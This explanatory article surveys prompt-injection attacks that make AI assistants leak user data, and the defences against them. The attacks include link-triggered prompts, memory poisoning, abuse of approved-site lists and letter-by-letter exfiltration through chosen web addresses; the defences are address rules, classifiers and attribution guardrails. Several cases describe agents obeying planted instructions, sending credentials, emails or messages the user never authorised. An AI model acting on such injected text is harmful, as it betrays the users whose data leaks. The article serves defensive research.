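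The follow-up concerned Claude's desktop app, which sent prompts from links without waiting for the user to press Enter. Anthropic changed the app so that a link only fills in the prompt box. People can still use the shortcut, but they now have to press Enter, which gives them a chance to read the prompt first.

Varonis' *Reprompt* describes a similar attack on Microsoft's Copilot Personal, in which a single click on a link to Microsoft's own site started a prompt. Copilot removed sensitive data from the first web request it made, but not from a repeat of the same request, so the attacker's prompt made it do everything twice. The attacker's server then answered each fetch with instructions for what to send next, so nobody could tell from the original link what the attacker would take. The leak continued even if the user closed the tab.

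Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web. Reprompt did not affect the business version of Copilot, but Varonis later found SearchLeak in that version, which also began with a prompt in a link. In CoSnitch, a prompt in the link normally only filled in the text box, but an undocumented addition to the address made Copilot run it immediately. The researchers learned of that addition by asking Copilot why it could not run prompts automatically. Microsoft patched CoSnitch in August 2026, and Varonis has seen no sign that anyone exploited it.

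Prompts that users are tricked into pasting are especially hard for a model to resist because they arrive as the user's own words. In one exercise, a researcher emailed an employee routine-looking instructions to paste into Claude Code, including a request to read the employee's cloud login details and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic notes that its model's defences rely on what the user intends, and here the user had entered the instruction. A rule against following instructions from web pages would not have helped either.

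### Saving a memory

Many assistants keep notes about their users from one conversation to the next. If someone mentions they have moved to London, Claude can save this and use it later to suggest local shops. An attacker can also try to add a note to the ones the assistant keeps.

In Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, Rehberger asked Claude Opus 4.7 to analyse an image. The image contained a puzzle whose solution was a set of false facts about the user, for instance that he was a NASA astronaut. Claude saved the false facts in five of ten attempts. Every time, it either remarked that the image might be an injection or questioned whether it should store them.

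Claude's instructions for the memory tool prohibit storing passwords or verbatim commands, such as an order to open a certain site with every message. Rehberger thinks it has become harder to plant lasting instructions in models like Opus. False facts are difficult to exclude with such rules because they look like the ordinary personal details the feature is meant to save.

The CoSnitch researchers planted an instruction in Copilot's memory by hiding text in a page the user asked Copilot to summarise. The user received a normal summary. In one example, the saved instruction made Copilot say that a known software flaw posed no risk. Such an instruction stays in memory until the user finds and deletes it, even if they change their password.

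Some companies already use hidden prompts for marketing. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites open an assistant with a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. This doesn't require private data to leave the assistant, so a defence designed to detect leaks would miss it. A satisfied customer might also ask an assistant to remember the same company as a trusted source, and the saved note could be identical.

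## Can the web address show whether a request is safe?

Software can check a web address before sending a request, and the check works the same way however persuasive a prompt injection is. Some products check whether the address belongs to an approved site, but this has failed in several of them. Others check whether someone other than the model wrote the exact address, since such an address is unlikely to contain private data. This has worked better, but it still leaks small amounts of data and blocks some pages that users want.

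### Approved-site lists

An approved-site list stops an attacker who can only receive data at their own domain, because the software won't contact that domain. But to write a good list, a company needs to know whether each site is reputable and whether any page on it could pass information to a stranger. A large site may have hundreds of services to check.

The list also has to cover what users need, which may be easy for an agent that works with three company systems but is hard for one that answers questions from the web. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) argues that retrieval tools need access to so many sources that approving them by domain is impractical. OpenAI similarly says that a strict list would produce frequent false alarms during browsing, because people visit far more than a handful of famous sites.

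### A trusted site that stores what it receives

Superhuman is an email program with an AI assistant. Its content security policy let the browser load images from docs.google.com, where Google hosts people's documents and its online forms. The owner of a form can create a link that submits prefilled answers as soon as someone opens it.

PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes how an attacker could use this. The attacker sent the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, the assistant copied the text of other emails into a link to the attacker's Google form and presented the link as an image. When the browser tried to load the image, Google saved the emails as a response to the form. A single answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails, and the user never had to open the attacker's email.

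Page requests of this kind should only read from a site, but Willison points out that Google Forms saves the data they carry. Superhuman had correctly assumed that Google was trustworthy, but Google still delivered the answers to the form's owner, as it does with any form.

Superhuman's assistant could also open web pages to answer questions, and this feature could reach any address, so an attacker could bypass the approved list. PromptArmor reported the forms problem on Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman turned off the affected features the following Monday, and the two companies published the case on 12 January 2026, after further fixes.

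### A domain that anyone could buy

Salesforce sells software for keeping customer records, and Agentforce is its AI agent. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets a company put a form on its website for potential customers to fill in. Their answers go into the company's records, so a stranger can write text that Agentforce will later read.

Researchers at Noma Security used this route in an attack they named ForcedLeak. When an employee asked Agentforce about a planted record, the agent collected the email addresses of other potential customers and put them into an image address. Salesforce's content security policy should have blocked the image, but it still allowed my-salesforce-cms.com, a domain whose registration had expired. According to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, anyone could buy the domain for $5. The researchers registered it and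 received the data in their server's log. *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* (Paganini, 2025) gives the severity as 9.4 out of 10.

The entry was presumably correct when Salesforce added it. Salesforce trusted whoever controlled the domain at the time, but the policy listed only the domain's name, which stayed the same when the registration lapsed.

Salesforce regained control of the domain and now checks the agent's links against a list of trusted addresses, according to The Hacker News (2025). TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that enforcement began on 8 September 2025, and that administrators had to list every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption. Administrators can list the sites their company uses without knowing everything those sites do with a request.

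Agentforce Coworker, a related Salesforce product, hides all web addresses by default. Salesforce's guide, *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, explains how to permit the ones a company needs. Its example is docs.google.com, the domain through which Superhuman's emails leaked. Agentforce Coworker may not have the same flaw, since it might show such an address only as a link to click. But an administrator who follows the example approves Google's forms along with its documents.

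### A logging service on the default list

The agent in Google's coding tool Antigravity can use a web browser to test the programs it writes, but the browser may only visit sites on an approved list. In November 2025, PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* reported that the default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and watch the requests that arrive there. Google may have listed the site because developers can use it to check what a program sends, but an attacker can use it in the same way.

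In the demonstration, a user asked the agent to follow an online guide to connecting an Oracle product. The guide contained an injection in one-point type. The agent gathered code and login details from the user's project, added them to a webhook.site address, and had the browser open it. A default setting should have kept the agent away from the file with the login details, but the agent read it with a terminal command.

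Removing webhook.site from the list would have stopped this version of the attack, but not the three other leaks PromptArmor found in Antigravity, which didn't need the browser.

Default lists have caused trouble for other coding agents too. dyb's *The Read-Only Lie* describes a June 2026 case in which Claude Code's list of pre-approved sites included Hugging Face, where people share AI models and data. Anthropic removed Hugging Face from the list after it turned out that an attacker could use the site to receive data. Anthropic's own api.anthropic.com had created a similar opening for file uploads.

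### Redirects

A redirect is a reply that sends the visitor's software to another address. Websites use redirects to shorten links, count clicks and forward people from pages that have moved. Some redirecting pages accept any destination named in the address the visitor requests. An attacker can then write an address that begins with an approved domain, followed by the attacker's server and the private data. OpenAI warns that software that checks only the domain at the start can approve the request and still end up at the attacker's site.

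The claude.com forwarding page in the Claudy Day attack was one of these, but it brought victims to the attacker's prompt. PromptArmor raised the risk of redirects sending data out after it found leaks in the AI features of Notion, a note-taking service. It advised Notion to make sure nobody could use its image server as a redirect to get around its content security policy.

A company can deal with ordinary redirects by checking each new address before its software follows it. This check doesn't work when an approved site fetches the destination itself, as Microsoft Teams did in EchoLeak and Bing did in SearchLeak, because the agent's software only sends a single request to the approved site and receives the reply.

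### Looking for secrets in the address

Software can also examine the rest of the address for signs of stolen data. Attackers often encode the data, but applications often encode ordinary values too. According to *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, a filter that flags encoded strings would probably raise many false alarms. Attackers can also change the encoding or send the data unencoded.

Some secrets have a recognisable format, so a narrower check is practical. Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, a recent Chinese edition of its guide to Claude's page-fetching tool, says that the tool refuses web addresses that appear to contain an API key or password, unless the user or developer supplied it. The tool also refuses addresses longer than 250 characters. That limit is too short for a whole document, but it leaves room for someone's name, home address and phone number.

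### Where did the exact address come from?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted a different approach, in which the software opens only web addresses written by people who couldn't have known your private data. Someone who doesn't know your bank balance, for example, can't include it in an address except by a lucky guess. An injected instruction therefore can't make the model put your data in an address that the software will open, and the software doesn't have to recognise which data is secret.

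For this to work, the software must compare the whole address and treat an approved address with a few characters added as a new one, because those characters could be the secret.

OpenAI relies on its crawler, a program that explores the public web and records the addresses it finds, without access to anyone's conversations. If the exact address ChatGPT is about to open isn't in those records, the software directs the model to try a different site or warns the user.

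According to Embrace The Red, ChatGPT has also treated an address as safe for the rest of a chat once the user has typed it in. This is sensible because the user asked for that address, but users can also paste in malicious ones.

OpenAI promises only that the agent won't quietly leak user data through the address itself. The page may still contain false information or another injection, because the crawler's record of a page doesn't show that its content is true or safe.

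Rehberger considers the check a significant improvement. His main practical worry is that some OpenAI developers might not know about it or use it. A few months later, PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* described a case that fits this worry. A user asked Codex, OpenAI's agent, to sort through their email, and an injected message made it display an "image" whose address submitted other emails to a Google form. No crawler could have recorded an address containing those emails, so Codex evidently loaded the image without the check. PromptArmor reported the leak to OpenAI on 21 April 2026, and OpenAI had fixed it by the time PromptArmor published its findings a month later.

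### Anthropic's rule

Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* says that Claude can use web_fetch, a page-fetching tool, to open an address only if the address has already appeared in the conversation, in a user's message, the results of tools that the developer runs, or the results of an earlier search or fetch. The tool won't open an address that Claude has composed. If the user names a page without giving its address, Claude can search for the page and fetch the address that the search returns.

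Checking whether an address has already appeared in the conversation is easier than running a crawler, and it lets Claude read a page that went online a minute ago. But whoever wrote the address may still have known the user's private data.

One difficulty is what counts as a "user message". In the Claude app, it is what the user typed or pasted. But a developer who builds an email summariser on Claude may put the text of each email into the user message. The rule then accepts addresses from strangers, as Willison (2025) pointed out when the tool came out. These addresses still don't contain the user's secrets, but the attacker has chosen them, which matters for the attacks described below.

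A tool may also repeat an address that the model wrote. If a developer gives Claude a tool for running code, Claude could write a program that prints an address with private data at the end. The address would appear in the tool's result, and by default web_fetch would accept it. Anthropic now gives developers a setting, url_sources, to exclude the results of particular tools, and uses a code-running tool as its example. Results from Anthropic's own code-execution tool don't count as a source even without this setting.

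Anthropic warns in its guide that some risk remains even with the rule, and it recommends using the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. Developers concerned about leaks can limit the number of fetches, allow only certain domains, or turn the tool off.

### The choice of address carries information

Rules of this kind limit what an address can contain, but the model still chooses which permitted address to open, and the site's owner can see that choice. For example, the London car search can pass OpenAI's check and still reveal to the site's owner which city the user is probably interested in.

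An attacker can assign one web address to each letter, so that the addresses an AI opens spell out data. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) used a letter-by-letter method to get data out of ChatGPT. At the time, ChatGPT opened at most ten addresses per prompt, so an attacker could obtain ten characters per prompt. The paper predicted a "cat and mouse game" for as long as ChatGPT could open arbitrary addresses.

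In January 2026, *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, showed that the method worked against a stricter rule. By then, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to an address it was given. Radware emailed the user a ready-made address for each letter and digit, and one for a space. When the user later asked ChatGPT to do something with their Gmail account, it read the email, found the private information, and opened the addresses that spelled it out. The requests came from OpenAI's servers before the user had seen any of the content.

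The requests could have arrived in the wrong order, so Radware made a separate set of addresses for each position in the text. There was one address for "a" as the first character, another for "a" as the second, and so on. Ten positions, each with 36 possible characters (26 letters and 10 digits), take 360 addresses, and the model never needs to visit the same one twice.

OpenAI had also prohibited ChatGPT from opening an attacker's web addresses stored in its memory. Radware got around this by planting an instruction in its memory to read the attacker's email before answering any message. The addresses then came from the email, which the rule allowed. Radware reported the problem on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

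After the fix, ChatGPT no longer opened a link merely because it appeared in an email. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a news article from January, says one way for such a link to qualify is to appear in a well-known public index. This blocks 360 addresses that an attacker made up the day before, but not an attacker whose website already has enough pages in the index. Embrace The Red notes that a larger blog probably has 36 indexed pages, and that OpenAI's paper on the check acknowledges this route. With thousands of pages, an attacker could assign whole words to addresses instead of single letters.

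### How much can an attacker learn?

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A choice among N equally likely addresses carries log₂ N bits, so a choice among 36 carries about 5.2 bits. Ten such choices can carry about 52 bits.

Suppose the software refuses to visit any address twice. The model then has 36 options for its first visit, 35 for its second, and 27 for its tenth. That allows 36 × 35 × … × 27 possible sequences, enough to encode about 50 bits, so the rule makes almost no difference to how much the model can send in ten visits. The rule does limit the total for a session to about 140 bits at most, because the model can't send anything more once it has visited all 36 addresses.

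| Addresses available | Repeat visits | Information in ten visits |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | allowed | 52 bits |
| 36 | refused | 50 bits |
| 36, with the order of visits unknown to the attacker | refused | 28 bits |
| 360, with 36 for each of ten positions | unnecessary | 52 bits |
| 1,024 | allowed | 100 bits |

Radware's position-by-position scheme lets an attacker recover everything that would otherwise be lost when requests are scrambled and addresses can't be repeated. It needs ten times as many addresses, which adds little work for the attacker if any address will do, but rather more if a crawler must already have found each one.

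These figures are upper limits, because a real model may make mistakes or stop partway. They are still large compared with some secrets. A six-digit security code contains about 20 bits, so four choices among 36 addresses are enough to send it if the model can convert the code into the attacker's numbering. Sending it one digit at a time takes six. A 128-bit encryption key takes 25 choices. A plain text file of 10,000 bytes would take more than 15,000, whereas Rehberger could send 30 MB in a single upload through Anthropic's Files API.

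Exact-address rules make it impractical to steal someone's documents, but an attacker can still steal a password or learn whether that person is pregnant. For a yes-or-no fact, the attacker needs only one address, because whether the model opens it reveals the answer.

### Paul's coffee shop

Ayush Paul's July 2026 attack on the Claude app used links in fetched pages instead of a list of ready-made addresses. According to *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026), Paul's website for a fictional coffee shop told Claude that it had to identify its user to pass a security check. The site told Claude to look for the user's profile in an alphabetical directory. It showed these instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking it would have seen nothing unusual.

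Each page had 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen. When Claude chose a letter, the server returned a page whose links all began with the letters chosen so far. Claude eventually opened an address that contained the user's full name. It never broke the rule, because every address it opened had appeared on the previous page. The server could put the name in its links only because Claude's choices had revealed it letter by letter.

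dyb estimates that the attack took about 30 fetches. At log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits, per fetch, that comes to about 143 bits. One of the leaked facts was Paul's home city, which he had never told Claude. Claude worked it out from the name of a school hackathon, which means that an attacker may obtain facts that the user doesn't know the assistant has.

OpenAI's crawler check would have made this site harder for an attacker to use. A crawler could record the first few levels of the directory, but a complete directory of ten-character names would need about 200 trillion pages. An attacker could still use a flat set of pages, as Radware did, because covering 27 characters in each of 30 positions takes only 810 pages.

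Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. Its fix stops web_fetch in the Claude app from following links in fetched pages, but developers who use the tool in their own products don't automatically get the same protection. According to the recent edition of Anthropic's guide, addresses from earlier fetches are still allowed by default, though developers can now exclude them while still allowing addresses from web searches.

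### Caching and repeat visits

Rehberger suggests two further measures on Embrace The Red. The assistant could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes and use it if the model requests the same address again. Or the software could refuse to visit an address more than once in a session. He hadn't tested whether OpenAI already did either.

Both would interfere with a simple alphabet of 36 addresses. If the model tried to spell "anna", the server would receive only one request for "a" and one for "n". Caching disrupts users less because they still get the page, although it may be slightly out of date. Anthropic's tool already caches pages by default, and its guide advises developers to bypass the cache only when the user asks for the latest content or the source changes quickly.

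Neither measure would have stopped Radware or Paul. Radware used a different address for every position, and each of Paul's addresses was longer than the last, so no address had to come up twice. The measures are easy to implement and worth having, but they mainly force an attacker to prepare more pages.

Caching would help much more if the copy dated from before the conversation. If the assistant gave the model a copy that a crawler had already saved, the site would receive no request, so its owner would learn nothing from the model's choice. However, the company would have to store many pages, and users would get old versions of pages where freshness matters most, such as news and prices.

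Developers can also limit the number of fetches. With five fetches, each to one of 36 addresses, an attacker can still get up to 26 bits, which is enough for a six-digit code. web_fetch has no limit by default, and any limit the developer sets applies to each turn, so the total over a long conversation can exceed it.

dyb proposes letting the agent follow links only on sites that the user has named in the conversation. This would stop an unfamiliar site that the agent reached through a search, but not one that the user had been tricked into naming. dyb also suggests watching for a series of fetches from one site in which each address is a character longer than the last. Long documentation with numbered pages can produce a similar pattern, so the detector would need other signals, such as unusually fast requests.

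### What the rules refuse

An exact-address rule blocks any address the model has just put together, even when the user asked for the result. In the London car search, the page for London may be in a public index, but the page for red hatchbacks under £6,000 within ten miles of the user's postcode almost certainly isn't. The same problem affects a chart whose figures are in its address. Neither feature works unless the address contains something from the conversation.

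Anthropic's rule prevents Claude from using the car-search address unless that exact address appears in a search result or the user supplies it. OpenAI's rule lets ChatGPT ask the user to approve the address, so the search is still possible but takes an extra step.

Private pages cause a different problem. A shared document with an unlisted link, a page on a company's internal network, or a parcel-tracking page won't be in a public index. Many of these addresses contain a long code that looks suspicious, but the sender created the code and already knows it, so a delivery company learns little when someone opens its emailed link except that it was opened. A crawler check can't distinguish this link from one the model has filled with private data, because neither is in the index. Anthropic's rule handles links to private pages better, since it accepts an address the user has pasted into the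 chat.

Harmless pages also fail OpenAI's check if they are new, obscure or not yet reached by the crawler. In the Claude app, the July 2026 fix affects even well-known public sites. If a user asks Claude to read a manual spread over twenty linked pages, Claude can open the first but can't follow its links to the rest. It has to find the other pages through a search, or the user has to paste in their addresses.

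## Can a detector tell the two apart from the text or from what influenced the action?

Unlike the address rules in the last section, a detector examines what the agent has read, so it might allow an unusual address that the user wanted and block an ordinary one that an attacker chose. Some detectors, called classifiers, check incoming text for injected instructions. Others estimate whether an action the agent proposes came from the user's request or from outside text. Both approaches stop many attacks, but neither directly measures whether the user authorized the action.

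### Classifiers that read the text

An injection classifier is usually a small language model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. It scores how closely each email, web page or tool result resembles an injection, and the software removes or blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold. A company can use the same classifier in many products because the classifier needs no information about the user or the task.

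Classifiers take little time to run. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared defences on AgentDojo, the collection of test tasks and attacks mentioned earlier. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model, a task under attack took 11.5 seconds on average without a defence, 10.1 with Meta's classifier Prompt Guard and 6.7 with another classifier, PIGuard. The classifiers shortened the runs by leaving the agent with less text to process.

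They also catch crude attacks. On Llama 3.3 70B, an injection telling the model to ignore its previous instructions succeeded 11.3% of the time without a defence and 1.7% with PIGuard. A classifier can add little on Gemini, where the same attack succeeded only 1.5% of the time without a defence, probably because developers now train their models on such well-known wording.

Injections that pose as a message from the user are harder for detectors to catch. They succeeded about 33% of the time on undefended Gemini and 17–20% of the time with Prompt Guard. PIGuard reduced this to under 2%, but the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 57.6% to 34.8%.

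*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports an even starker trade-off in a test of web agents. Without a defence, the agent completed 99% of legitimate tasks and 31% of attacks succeeded. With PIGuard, only 13% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed just 8% of legitimate tasks. With Prompt Guard, it still completed 99% of legitimate tasks, but 26% of attacks succeeded.

An attacker who can keep trying does much better. On 61 AgentDojo cases with Gemini, He and colleagues let an automated attacker make up to 200 attempts per case, using feedback from the defence. Success against PIGuard rose from 4.9% to 52.5%. A simpler defence, which uses an ordinary language model to remove injected instructions, had stopped every fixed attack in this sample and had caused few legitimate tasks to fail in the larger test. The automated attacker still beat it in 29.5% of cases.

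### Emails that differ in one clause

Injections don't have to look like instructions. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested classifiers on 4,200 pairs of emails to an office worker whose AI assistant can send replies. In one pair, the contracts department asks for a response to a draft supplier agreement. The two versions are identical except that one states that company policy has already authorized the worker's assistant to send acknowledgements, while the other just says that an automated reply would be fine.

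The researchers measured each classifier's AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen email claiming authority scores higher than a randomly chosen neutral one. A perfect classifier gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. Prompt Guard got 0.43 and its successor, Prompt Guard 2, got 0.59.

The test was deliberately difficult. A language model wrote the emails, with instructions to avoid typical injection wording and to mention the assistant in both versions so that the word couldn't be used to tell them apart. The scores show that these two classifiers miss such claims, but they don't measure how often real attackers make them.

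The researchers also gave the emails to two language models acting as the assistant. Sometimes the user asked only for a summary, so the assistant should not have sent anything. At other times the user asked it to reply where needed. The table shows how often each model sent an email.

| Model | Summary only, neutral email | Summary only, claimed authority | Replies requested, neutral email | Replies requested, claimed authority |
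|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign 70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

SecAlign, a version of Llama with extra training to resist prompt injection, sent more unwanted emails than ordinary Llama. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that this training may have been designed for a simpler kind of attack and conflicted with their system prompt, which told the assistant to send emails without asking whenever appropriate. The problem didn't appear on 4,300 injections that people wrote for a public contest, where neither model sent anything. But when the researchers asked the models to report suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of these injections and SecAlign only 54.6%.

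When the user wanted a summary, the false claim of authority raised the send rate by a surprisingly small three or four percentage points. Both models' main mistake was sending replies the user hadn't asked for, whichever version of the email they read.

The classifiers could not determine the right decision from the email alone. By the researchers' own standard, the assistant should send a reply if the user asked for replies and not otherwise, whatever the clause says. Even a perfect detector of authority claims would have blocked replies that the user wanted.

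### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian explain these failures with contextual integrity, the theory of privacy from the first section. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed it in 2004, and it holds that no information is simply private or public. A patient expects a doctor to know their diagnosis, and perhaps to pass it to a specialist, but not to tell the patient's employer. The theory describes norms like these with five parameters.

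Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from disclosures to an agent's actions in general, and treat whoever asked for the action as the sender. The London car search then looks like this:

| Parameter | Question | User who wants a car | User who wants an article summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who asked for the action? | The user | The article's writer |
| Receiver | Who gets the information? | The owner of example.com | The owner of example.com |
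| Subject | Whose information is it? | The user's | The user's |
| Information type | What is it? | A home city | A home city |
| Transmission principle | On what condition may it flow? | The user asked for local cars | The user agreed to no such search |

The two cases differ only in the sender and the transmission principle. An attacker can lie about both, for instance by making a request appear to come from the user or claiming that the user has already agreed. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian interpret many known injections as false values for one of the parameters.

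An agent can also get the parameters wrong without any attacker. In 100 test email threads, a colleague asked the assistant to do something the user had authorized, such as updating a tracker, and also to message an outside contact, which the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that outside messages needed their approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. A classifier would have no attack to detect in these threads because the colleague's request was honest.

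Past behaviour can help an agent work out what a user has delegated. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of requests that went beyond its task, and this fell to 7.0% when it had first seen earlier, legitimate requests. The rate fell less for Gemini 3 Pro (from 32.2% to 24.2%) and GPT-5.4 (from 36.2% to 24.5%).

### An impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate actions. An attacker can invent whatever fact would make an action appropriate, such as a department head's approval of a travel refund. If the agent can't tell an invented approval from a real one, it has to accept both or refuse both. An attacker can also appeal to the user's interests, for example by writing that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave.

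The paper's appendix formalizes the argument. Suppose two situations look identical to the agent, even after it has checked everything it can. In one the action is appropriate, and in the other an attacker has created the same appearance. The agent must act with the same probability, p, in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and wrongly blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

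The proof is correct, but it assumes that such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker can control. If a trusted source can tell the agent whether the action is appropriate, the two situations no longer look the same and the theorem does not apply to them.

Some claims are easy to check. Claude Cowork's software now recognises an attacker's upload by its key, and a company could have its agent look up refund approvals in the accounting system rather than rely on an email. A digital signature can confirm who sent a message, but not that its contents are true. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that each such check covers only some claims, while attackers can keep inventing new claims. Their argument is plausible for an agent that deals with strangers all day, but less so for one that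 pays invoices from a single system. They don't measure how often agents face claims that nobody can check.

An agent could handle all 8,400 emails correctly by ignoring the disputed clause and following the user's request, so their own email pairs do not show an unavoidable error. The argument applies when the user wants an outsider's claim to count, as in "pay the refunds that the department head has approved", and the only record of the approval is an email that anyone could have written.

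The theorem also doesn't account for how common attacks are or how much harm each error does. Suppose one in 100 of these indistinguishable requests is an attack. Refusing them all blocks 99 legitimate requests for every attack it prevents. That may be reasonable for large payments to strangers, but hardly for meeting confirmations.

### Measuring what influenced an action

Some newer guardrails estimate how much a text contributed to an action, rather than judging the text itself. If an agent asked to summarise an article starts sending email, something other than the user's request presumably caused it, even if the article's wording looks harmless.

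Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, a project by Google and Seoul National University, use this idea to decide when an expensive check is worthwhile. Many defences clean or verify everything the agent reads, which slows it down even though most of the text is harmless. CausalArmor waits until the agent proposes an action that could do damage, such as sending a message or writing a file. A small language model then calculates how probable that action is given everything the agent has read. It repeats the calculation without the user's request, and then without each tool result in turn. The influence of each part is

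influence = log P(action, given everything) − log P(action, given everything except that part).

Suppose the action has a 50% probability with the full input, 5% without the user's request and 40% without a certain email. The request's influence is ln(0.50/0.05), or about 2.3, and the email's influence is ln(0.50/0.40), or about 0.2. The user's request seems to be the main reason for the action, so the agent can proceed.

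If a tool result has more influence than the user's request, a larger model rewrites it to remove any instructions while keeping the facts. The software also deletes the agent's reasoning from that point on, since it may already repeat the attacker's plan, and the agent decides again. A false alarm therefore delays the task but doesn't necessarily stop it.

Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on a simulated shop assistant using Gemini 3 Pro, where an attacking model could read the conversation and alter the product catalogue. The attack success rate fell from 88.9% to 3.7%. The assistant completed 71.0% of legitimate tasks, compared with 73.6% without a defence and 55.1% with PIGuard, and took 38% longer. They warn that an attacker might spread an instruction over several passages so that no single passage has much influence, and they recommend using CausalArmor only alongside other defences.

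Wang and colleagues' AgentWatcher finds the passages that received the most attention from a language model as it produced the action. A second model receives only these passages, the user's task, the proposed action and a list of rules, and decides whether the passages contain an injection. One rule allows instructions that the agent needs for the user's task. In the researchers' own test on AgentDojo, attack success fell from 22% to 1% or less, and the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 73% to 71%.

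AttriGuard, the system by He and colleagues, has the agent's model choose its next action again after another model has toned down the outside text. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that, according to the text, someone should send the report. If the agent proposes the same action again, AttriGuard allows it. If the agent proposes the same kind of action with different details, another model decides whether to allow it. If the agent no longer proposes the action, AttriGuard blocks it. The attacks in the fixed test set never succeeded against AttriGuard, and the automated attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini. AttriGuard roughly triples the time a task takes.

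He et al. did not aim to cover an important case, where the user lets outside content fully determine the action. For example, if a user asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file, anyone who can edit the file can add an item, and the agent will be doing what the user asked when it carries out that item. They also removed such cases from their tests, so the results don't show how AttriGuard would handle them.

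### Alice and Mallory

Legitimate actions may also depend heavily on outside text when the user has delegated much less. *Influence Is Not Authority* gives three versions of a bank transfer. In the first, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice and supplies her account number. In the second, the user leaves out the number and the agent gets it from a banking tool. In both, the agent sends the same amount to the same account, as the user wanted. In the third, text returned by the tool leads the agent to send the money to Mallory instead.

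The researchers built 24 sets of cases like this, covering money transfers, emails, calendar invitations and new members of a Slack workspace. They scored each action by comparing how much the user and outside text influenced it, as CausalArmor does. They couldn't get the original code for this measure, so they rebuilt it from the published description and ran it with two scoring models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B.

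Getting the necessary detail from a tool moved the score towards "attack" in all 24 cases with both models, by an average of 1.18 with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma. Changing the action to an unauthorized one, such as paying Mallory, moved the score further in the same direction, but only by an average of 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma. Getting the detail from a tool, which is harmless, had the larger effect in 23 of the 24 cases with Llama but only 14 with Gemma.

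The measure correctly shows that the lookup has a large influence on the transfer, since the agent can't pay Alice without the account number. But the user chose Alice, and the banking tool has no authority to choose someone else. If a score combines these facts into one number, a detector can't recover them from that number.

Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. With the threshold set to flag no authorized actions, the Llama scores caught 12 of 48 unauthorized actions and the Gemma scores caught 18. When the researchers flagged every action on which outside text had more influence than the user, the Llama scores caught 36 of the 48 unauthorized actions but also flagged 30 of 48 authorized ones.

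The researchers constructed these cases and inserted the unauthorized actions themselves instead of waiting for an attack to fool an agent. Being flagged by CausalArmor is also less serious than it sounds. In a separate check, the rebuilt version flagged 18 of 26 harmless decisions, and the rewriting that followed took about 2.4 seconds on average. The study doesn't show that those tasks failed, and Kim and colleagues' own tests suggest that few would.

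### What the guardrails stop

When an alarm cancels the action, a false alarm blocks something the user authorized. *Influence Is Not Authority* also tested AgentWatcher on the 24 sets of cases. AgentWatcher did quite well when the outside text agreed with the user, flagging 4 of the 24 authorized actions and 21 of the 24 unauthorized ones. When the outside text contradicted the user, it flagged all 24 authorized actions and all 24 unauthorized ones. So it raised an alarm even when the agent ignored the hostile text and was about to make the authorized payment to Alice.

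In the researchers' setup, an alarm cancels the agent's pending tool calls and deletes the earlier tool results. On 200 separate AgentDojo inputs that all contained an attack, turning on AgentWatcher reduced attack success from 16% to 0%, but also reduced the share of users' tasks completed from 60% to 28%. This is compatible with the much smaller loss Wang and colleagues found, because they measured it on tasks with no attack present. Together, the results suggest that AgentWatcher rarely interferes with users' tasks until someone plants hostile text, and then stops many of them along with the attack. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt an agent might be able to exploit this, though the study didn't test such an attack.

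AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorized actions and 36.3% of unauthorized ones, in 240 runs of each. The runs repeat the same 24 cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference goes from 36 percentage points fewer blocks for unauthorized actions to 15 points more. The data therefore don't establish which kind of action AttriGuard blocks more often.

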